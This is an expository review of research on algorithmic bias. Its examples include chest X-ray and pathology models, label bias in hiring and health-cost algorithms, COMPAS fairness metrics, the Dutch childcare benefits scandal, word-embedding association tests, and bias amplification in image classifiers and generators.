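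In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. After training a model to detect a disease, they froze its internal representation of the images and tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's age, race or sex from it. Models whose representations contained more of this information also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the label was "no finding", 0.71 for race when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect pneumothorax. The largest gaps between age groups were about 30 percentage points.

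This is still a correlation, and a model can encode information that it doesn't use. Removing the information gives better evidence. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's representation, and penalises the main network when the prediction is correct. For an enlarged heart, standard models' false negative rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. This method and another that gives extra weight to the worst-served group closed that gap with a similar AUC. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, in line with the known conflict between these two measures.

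The corrections often failed to carry over to new hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap on X-rays from other American hospitals, Spain and Vietnam, for 16 combinations of disease and patient group. In five, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, it was positive but weak. In a separate test, a model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes in underdiagnosis. On the Boston data, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

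When models were used at new sites, those chosen for having the least demographic information in their representations were, on average, fairer than those chosen for having the smallest fairness gap on the original data. But removing demographic information isn't always right. For example, sex is a risk factor for breast cancer, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate.

### Foundation models

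The models above learned from disease labels. Many newer systems are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data and then use for many tasks. One kind learns to match X-rays with radiologists' written reports, and can then check for a disease by comparing an image with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia". This avoids the labelling software's mistakes, but the model still learns from the reports, which don't mention diseases the radiologist overlooked.

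Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero. On 666 images from CheXpert, it roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But its false negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, with the largest gaps between White men and Black women. On the larger Boston dataset, it classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or between 18 and 40.

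They also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in the Spanish data. The false negative rates of men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 findings, and those of the youngest and oldest adults differed by more than 20 points for 45. Some of these figures are less certain than they appear. For multiple nodules, they report a 24.1-point gap between the sexes, with a confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0, from only 102 images. If half of those images were of women, an ordinary calculation would give a margin of error of more than 10 points either way. The model used a single threshold per condition for all patients, so part of the difference between the model and the radiologists may come from the shifted scores that Lotfinia and colleagues describe.

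Training without labels did not reliably make models fairer. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy on data from Boston, where its training data came from, but generally larger gaps on data from other hospitals.

Anurag Vaidya, Richard Chen and colleagues found in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (2024) that common methods for analyzing tissue images had a higher AUC for White patients than for Black patients. The gap was 3 points for identifying types of breast cancer and 10.9 points for types of lung cancer. Features from larger foundation models reduced such gaps but did not eliminate them.

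### Doctors who use the models

A biased score harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested whether biased AI changes clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. An ordinary model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but models given a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11. Showing the clinicians which part of the image had influenced the model did little to prevent this drop. Their judgement was therefore not a dependable safeguard, although the researchers had made the bias much cruder than anything a developer would knowingly sell.

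A model that works equally well on all skin tones can still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Matthew Groh, Omar Badri and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a model designed to be fair improved both groups' accuracy by more than a third. The primary-care doctors' gap widened because they improved more on light skin, though they also diagnosed disease on dark skin more accurately with the model than without it.

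Both experiments used simulated cases. Trials with real patients mostly measure the average benefit. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found more cancers, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. The 2026 review of pigmented skin lesions included only one test of dermatologists working with AI and concluded that this was too little evidence to recommend the practice.

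Most of the harm attributed to skewed imaging datasets is inferred rather than observed. Researchers have repeatedly measured unequal errors on archived images and have seen doctors follow biased advice in simulations, but none of the studies described here followed real patients and found that a skewed dataset had delayed someone's treatment or made them sicker. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues inferred delays from what would happen if a hospital used their models to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Their warning is reasonable, and such harm could easily go unnoticed because a patient whom a model wrongly labels healthy may never learn of the mistake. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical models on data from outside hospitals, so a hospital that buys a model may not know how well it works on its own patients.

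## Latent bias in records of past decisions

The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays was not settled because the labels came from doctors' reports, and nobody knew how often the doctors had been wrong about each group. Many models outside medicine have the same problem. A hiring model may learn from managers' past decisions about applicants, and a model intended to predict crime may learn from arrests. If managers undervalued women, or police arrested members of one group more readily, a model can predict those decisions or arrests accurately and still misjudge women's ability or how likely members of that group are to commit crimes.

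### How wrong labels affect a model

Suppose half of men and half of women are qualified for a job. A company's recruiters recorded every man correctly, but they recorded 30% of the qualified women as unsuitable. Favier and colleagues give an equation for this kind of label bias. Among people in group $a$ with the same features, let $p$ be the true share who are qualified and $q$ the share whom the records mark as suitable. Then

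$$q = (1 - u_a)\,p + v_a\,(1 - p)$$

where $u_a$ is the share of qualified people in the group whom the recruiters marked unsuitable, and $v_a$ is the share of unqualified people whom they marked suitable. For women in this example, $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0$, so

$$q = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

The records therefore show 50% of men but only 35% of women as suitable. Adding more records of the same kind reduces the standard error of the women's figure from about 4.8 percentage points with 100 women to about 0.5 with 10,000, but the figure is still wrong.

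The same distortion applies to each woman's score. Because $q = 0.7p$, a woman who has a 60% chance of being qualified gets a score of 42%. If the company interviews everyone with a score of at least 50%, a man needs a true chance of 50%, while a woman needs 71%.

A model that exactly reproduced the company's records would have a false negative rate of zero for both sexes when tested against those records, but 30% for women and zero for men when tested against people's real qualifications.

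If the company knew $u$ was 0.3, it could correct for it without retraining the model, by dividing each woman's score by 0.7 or lowering the threshold for women to 35%. But the company can't work out $u$ from the records alone. They would also show 35% if the recruiters had made no mistakes and only 35% of women were qualified, or if 70% were qualified and the recruiters had rejected half of them. Favier and colleagues show that if label bias can explain a dataset, more than one set of error rates usually fits it. Choosing between them requires outside information or an assumption about what the data would look like in a fair world.

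Sometimes the records can at least rule out an assumption. In one dataset invented by Favier and colleagues, the records mark every man with a doctorate as suitable and every man with only a bachelor's degree as unsuitable. The paper assumes that errors depend only on a person's sex and true suitability. On that assumption, the recruiters made no mistakes about men, since any regular error would have broken one of these patterns, and the true share of suitable men is the recorded 71%. The records mark two thirds of women with doctorates as suitable, so the recruiters rejected at most a third of qualified women. The recorded share of suitable women is 27%, so the true share is at most 41%. Wrong labels therefore can't account for the whole gap between the sexes.

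The same dataset does fit the weaker assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable. At every level of education, the recorded rate for women is two thirds of the rate for men, as it would be if the recruiters had rejected a third of qualified women. The rest of the gap comes from the men's higher degrees. The equation can't determine whether a fair hiring model should preserve that part, because that is a question about education and justice.

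### Why deleting the group often fails

An obvious response is to delete sex from the data. If there are equal numbers of men and women and no other feature gives a clue to sex, the model can only learn the average of the two recorded rates:

$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 35\% = 42.5\%$$

The gap disappears, although 42.5% is too low for both sexes. The low figure does no harm if the company ranks applicants and interviews a fixed number. If it interviews only those who score above a threshold, some qualified men could miss an interview because of the recruiters' mistakes about women.

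Real applications usually do contain clues to sex. Suppose a person's other features imply a probability $w$ that the person is a woman, but have nothing to do with qualifications. The model will then predict a recorded suitability of

$$50\% - 15w \text{ percentage points}$$

If the features indicate the correct sex 90% of the time, the model scores applicants who appear to be women at 36.5% and those who appear to be men at 48.5%. The average score is then 37.7% for women and 47.3% for men, so 9.6 points of the original 15-point gap have returned. Any feature more common among women goes with a lower recorded rate of suitability, so giving it a negative weight reduces the loss, even if the model never infers anyone's sex.

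Joshua Loftus and colleagues point out that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that a person's vocabulary may reveal gender (2018, excerpted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). Deleting every proxy for race or gender is rarely practical, because many also contain useful information. In the same reader, Matt Kusner and Loftus give the example of previous offences, which may help predict future ones but can also reflect racial bias in policing. They describe a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

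Deleting the attribute also makes some fixes impossible. A company that no longer knows which applicants are women can't apply the 35% threshold to them or check whether the gap has returned.

### Health costs in place of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the label it was trained on, which is unusual for outsiders.

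The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. Race was not an input. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

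The software, however, showed little racial bias in predicting cost, which was its label. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and lower trust in doctors still reduced the care that Black patients received. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

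This differs slightly from the hiring example because the bills were accurate. The error came from using them to measure need.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features. They changed only what the models learned to predict, which makes this a controlled retraining. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

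| Label | Black share of those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients were also sicker overall, though they accounted for less of the spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, so total cost is a questionable target even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

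The study's larger, often quoted effect, an increase in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so the 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

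The doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the worst predicted health, would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

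These experiments show how the label caused unequal output, and the enrolment figures show that unequal decisions followed. The evidence of harm is less direct, because Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow patients who missed out on the programme to see whether their health suffered. They relied instead on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

The study had consequences beyond the manufacturer. New York regulators told Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the software, to stop using it or rebut the findings, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Milliman, a competitor, used similar measures to test its own risk models for racial bias. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review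 the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms. It is unclear whether hospitals still use the version of Optum's software that predicts cost alone.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) analysed the case further and found that an alternative algorithm could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy when accuracy meant predicting illness. The test did not establish this when accuracy meant predicting cost. A developer who judges alternatives by how well they predict cost may therefore wrongly conclude that fairness requires giving up accuracy.

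When no better label is available, choosing different features can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, the faulty label, one with all 150 features and the other without past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past spending predicts future spending very well, so including it made the larger model's scores track cost more closely and illness less closely.

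### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is probably the best-known example of latent bias in hiring, but the public evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

According to these people, a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years, and tracked about 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such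 as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon changed the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the sources said the models could still find other ways to discriminate. A list of forbidden words would include "women's" but probably not "executed", which has an innocent meaning and is only somewhat more common among men.

The report does not explain what the label was, so it is hard to say which kind of bias this was. If the models predicted whom Amazon had hired, and recruiters had undervalued women, the models would have reproduced the recruiters' decisions. But if women and men had succeeded at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have predicted failure, however few women had applied. Perhaps the models instead gave high scores to résumés that resembled those of past applicants or employees, in which case a shortage of women could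 by itself have caused the penalty. Goodman gives this second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the ACLU.

It is also unclear whether the tool affected anyone's application. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The project ended partly because of bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It published no error rates or data, so outsiders cannot check how large the bias was.

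### COMPAS and the two standards of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire and other information to estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10, which its developer, Northpointe, groups into low, medium and high risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

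ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction that someone will reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, with some of the rates worked out from the published counts:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
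| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, of those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| Arrested again, of those rated low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica found that among defendants whom the police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score, and about three times as likely to have received a high score. It concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

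Northpointe replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested, whatever their race. The last two rows of the table roughly support this. If anything, Black defendants were slightly more likely to be rearrested than White defendants in the same category.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they used different denominators. ProPublica measured what share of the people who were not rearrested had received high scores. Northpointe measured what share of the people with a given score were rearrested.

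These standards generally conflict when the groups have different rates of the outcome. Let $p$ be the share of a group whom the police arrest again, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. As a share of the group, the correct positive predictions are $p(1 - \text{FNR})$ and the false ones are $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. The ratio of false to correct positives must also equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, which gives

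$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, everything on the right side of the equation is equal except $p/(1-p)$. The group with the higher rearrest rate must then have the higher false positive rate, even if the software has no flaw and nobody intended the gap. For example, if the PPV were 60% and the false negative rate 35% in both groups, the rearrest rates from Broward County would give a false positive rate of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants.

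*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves that scores can be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups only in special cases, such as when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result the same year. In Broward County, prediction was imperfect and the groups had different rates, so Northpointe could not have met both standards by improving its software slightly. It could have chosen a different compromise, however, and these results don't show that the actual one was fair.

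*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too large a share of people who had reoffended. Correcting this lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, but the share of positive predictions that came true did, as expected when entry into a dataset depends on the outcome. The main figures in ProPublica's complaint therefore still hold, but the calibration figures in the table are less reliable.

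### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests. An arrest requires that the police learn of an offence and act on it, so the same behaviour can lead to different labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle that found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that ticket rates differed between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

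Label bias of this kind can make groups that behave identically appear different. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B. If the police arrest nobody wrongly, the equation for label bias gives rearrest rates of 40% and 30%. A score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests would then give group A a higher average risk than group B.

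Neither standard in the COMPAS dispute would detect this. Some of the apparent false positives would be people who reoffended but weren't arrested, and there would be more of them in B. The conflict between the two standards would disappear if anyone could measure crime itself, because the true rates are equal. In Broward County, nobody knows how much of the difference in rearrest rates came from policing and how much from behaviour. The table is therefore evidence of unequal output, but it can't show how much of the inequality biased labels caused. It also doesn't show how judges used the scores or whether defendants would have fared better without them.

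The choice of features matters too. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to commit another crime, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will treat the address as a sign of danger, even though it suggests, if anything, a lower risk of offending.

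Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to leave a feature out. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the other features and $Z$ the feature in question. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out improves the prediction of $Y$ whenever

$$E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \quad \text{and} \quad E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

have opposite signs. In words, among people who are otherwise similar, the feature goes with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. A developer can calculate the second quantity from the data, but the first depends on the unobserved outcome.

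One experiment tested the effect of leaving out the neighbourhood, using records of 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in a large American county. The researchers used real arrests but simulated the crimes, because no dataset records every offence. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It hurt when they assumed that those people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. The experiment did not test which assumption is true.

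### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The false fraud accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal caused the best-documented harm of any case in this section. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and fell deeply into debt. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It is still unclear how much of this harm began with skewed training data.

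Favier and colleagues point to selection bias in the tips from citizens. Their explanation assumes that the benefits model learned from a fraud register called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*. But the register is better known as a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and the Dutch data protection authority dealt with it separately from the model, so the link between the tips and the model's scores is less certain than their account implies.

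The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had discriminated by using whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the model that selected applications for checks. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, also treated the use of nationality as a central fault in the design. According to the report, the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. If officials had examined foreign parents more closely or judged them more harshly, those labels would have contained latent bias, and the nationality indicator would have made it easy for the model to learn that bias.

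These explanations are compatible, but they call for different fixes. Balancing the tips would not correct officials' biased judgements, and deleting nationality might not help much if other features revealed it. Without a retraining experiment, how much each cause contributed is unknown.

The model was mainly used to choose which applications an official would check. Small mistakes turned into enormous debts because of a separate all-or-nothing rule, which the tax administration applied for years. Under this rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected their childcare agency, and those investigations did not depend on the model's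 scores.

An invented example separates the effect of the model from that of the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose 10% of both Dutch and foreign parents have a missing receipt for €100, and every parent receives €10,000 a year in benefits. The model sends 2% of Dutch parents and 4% of foreign parents for checks. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a checked parent with a missing receipt loses the full €10,000, so the average loss is €20 per Dutch parent and €40 per foreign parent. If officials reclaimed only the undocumented €100, the averages would be 20 and 40 cents. In both cases the model makes foreign parents twice as likely to lose money, and the rule makes each loss a hundred times larger. A model with equal error rates would have distributed the checks more fairly, but parents of every nationality who missed a receipt would still have risked financial ruin.

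## Latent bias in text and images

Most text and images on the web contain no judgement that someone could later check, unlike a recruiter's decision that a candidate is unsuitable. A caption like "a woman cooking dinner" is usually accurate, and its author probably wasn't expressing a view about who ought to cook. But a model trained on millions of these captions can learn to associate kitchens with women, and then label a man at a stove as a woman.

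### From co-occurrence to association

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured how closely activities in a set of photographs go with one gender. If $c(o,g)$ is the number of times that activity $o$ appears with a person of gender $g$, their bias score is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

The denominator counts the activity with every gender. In imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for what people are doing, about 66 of every 100 people cooking were women and 34 were men. The score for cooking and women is therefore 66/(66 + 34), or 0.66. With two genders, a score above 0.5 means the activity appears more often with that gender than with the other.

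A model that has to label both the activity and the person's gender can use this skew to reduce its errors. Let $x$ be what the photograph shows of the person. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone who is cooking is a woman are

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid x)}{P(\text{man} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{woman})}{P(x \mid \text{man})} \cdot \frac{0.66}{0.34}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a cook from behind, and the person's hair and clothes favour "man" by 3 to 2. The first factor is then 2/3 and the second is about 1.94, so the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour of "woman". If men and women had cooked equally often in the training data, the model would have predicted "man". A neural network doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but minimising the loss pushes it towards the same answers. Using the skew makes the model more accurate overall, but most of its mistakes are on men who cook.

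### Word vectors and the association test

Before today's language models, many programs represented each word as a vector, much as face matchers represent photographs. One popular method, GloVe, counts how often pairs of words co-occur, meaning that they appear near each other in text, and fits the vectors to those counts. Words that appear near similar words therefore get similar vectors. If "nurse" appears near "she" and "her" more often than "engineer" does, the vector for "nurse" will tend to lie closer to the vectors for female words.

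Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, developed a test for such associations. They took GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words, such as $X$ (engineer, programmer) and $Y$ (nurse, librarian), with two sets of attribute words, such as $A$ (he, man) and $B$ (she, woman). The first step is to calculate how much closer each target word $w$ is to $A$ than to $B$, using the cosine similarity that face matchers also use:

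$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

Suppose the scores are 0.10 for "engineer", 0.06 for "programmer", −0.02 for "librarian" and −0.14 for "nurse". The first two average 0.08 and the last two average −0.08, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.092, gives a $d$ of about 1.7, where the maximum is 2. To check whether chance could explain their result, the researchers compared it with the results of dividing the same words into two sets in other ways.

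They took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how much faster people are at pairing some concepts than others. These are some of the effect sizes:

| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
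| Male names with careers, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The table doesn't show that the vectors were more prejudiced than people, because the effect sizes for people depend on how much individuals vary, while those for the vectors depend on how much words vary. The effect size also doesn't reflect how large the differences in similarity are, so dividing every score in the example by ten would still give an effect size of 1.7. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a later proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

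The study is still good evidence that ordinary text contains these associations and that a simple statistical method picks them up, but it does not show that every model must keep them. The title of the published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), no longer includes the word "necessarily".

### When the output is more skewed than the data

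Zhao and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs in which 66% of the people cooking were women. The model labelled 84% of the people cooking in new photographs as women, an example of bias amplification. Across 212 activities, bias scores moved an average of 0.050 further in the direction of the existing skew, though fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Across 66 kinds of object in a second collection, MS-COCO, the average was 0.036.

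It may seem odd that a model would exaggerate a pattern when its training rewards it for matching the data. One reason is that the model has to choose a single answer. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in half of the photographs, and the other half give no clue. For the unclear ones, always answering "woman" is right 66% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 66% of them and "man" for the rest is right only 55% of the time. The most accurate strategy therefore labels all the unclear cooks as women, and the share of women in the output becomes

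$$0.5 \times 66\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 83\%$$

If the model reported probabilities instead, it could give each cook whose gender is unclear a 66% chance of being a woman, and the average would match the data. The share of unclear photographs is hypothetical, but Zhao and colleagues' model often had to guess. It correctly identified an activity and a participant or object in it only about 24% of the time.

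They remedied this by adjusting the predictions for all the test photographs together, so that the gender ratio for each activity or object stayed close to the ratio in the training data. On MS-COCO, this reduced the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a simpler remedy. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Changing the threshold for "man" to correct this reduced the amplification to 0.001.

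They also argued that the measure was faulty. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so Zhao and colleagues' score classed ovens as male-leaning. But MS-COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women, so 56% is lower than expected. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

The old measure also can't distinguish between a model that predicts "man" from a keyboard and one that predicts "keyboard" from a man. For keyboards, the mistakes came from the gender labels. Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed a measure with a separate number for each direction. *DPA* (2024) found that this measure shows no amplification when the training data is perfectly balanced, however biased the model's output is.

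In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) controlled the skew in training data to find out when models amplify it. They turned some pictures into negatives, creating two artificial groups, and varied how often each group appeared with each label. Models trained on evenly divided data showed no amplification, since there was no skew to amplify. Models trained on partially skewed data consistently amplified the skew. Those with too little capacity amplified it strongly, probably because they relied on the easiest feature to detect, which was whether a picture was a negative. Early in training, models amplified the skew when the group was easier to recognise than the correct label, and dampened it when the label was easier.

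These are controlled retraining experiments, so they show that the data and the choice of model together caused the amplification. But real groups are harder to tell apart than negatives and ordinary pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

### Image generators and their captions

Comparing an image generator with its training data is harder, because users don't write requests the way web authors write captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written request into a picture. For each of 62 occupations, they used four requests such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and generated 500 pictures per request. They then compared the percentage of women in these pictures, $G$, with the percentage in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation,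 $T$:

$$\text{amplification} = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated ones, a gap of 15 points. The average gap across all occupations was 12.6 points.

Much of this amplification came from comparing the output with training captions that were worded differently from the requests. People often mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The requests never mentioned gender, so the closest comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. Women made up only 10% of the engineers in those captions, the same share as in the output. Using only captions without gender words reduced the average amplification to 8.7 points, and also choosing captions with wording similar to the requests reduced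 it to 4.4.

When the researchers used the training captions as requests, amplification fell to 0.7 points. This figure slightly understates the problem, because more than half of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.1 points.

The model therefore reproduced its data more faithfully than the first comparison suggested. This makes little difference to someone who asks for pictures of an engineer and gets men in nine out of ten, but it matters more to a developer, who could rewrite captions to mention gender consistently or add pictures of women whose captions just say "engineer".

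### How much comes from the training data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for the source of such associations in one of the main public collections of captioned web images. They used software to find about 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender and race or ethnicity. The software classified 42% of these people as men and 35% as women, and could not assign a single gender to the rest.

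They then retrieved the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. People who appeared to be Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the whole collection, and people who appeared to be Black were about one and a half times as common. White people were 22% less common than expected.

To connect the data with the models, they counted how often each of more than 2,000 words for jobs and social roles appeared with pictures of women rather than men. They compared these counts with gender associations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and in Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, the counts explained 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias across the words.

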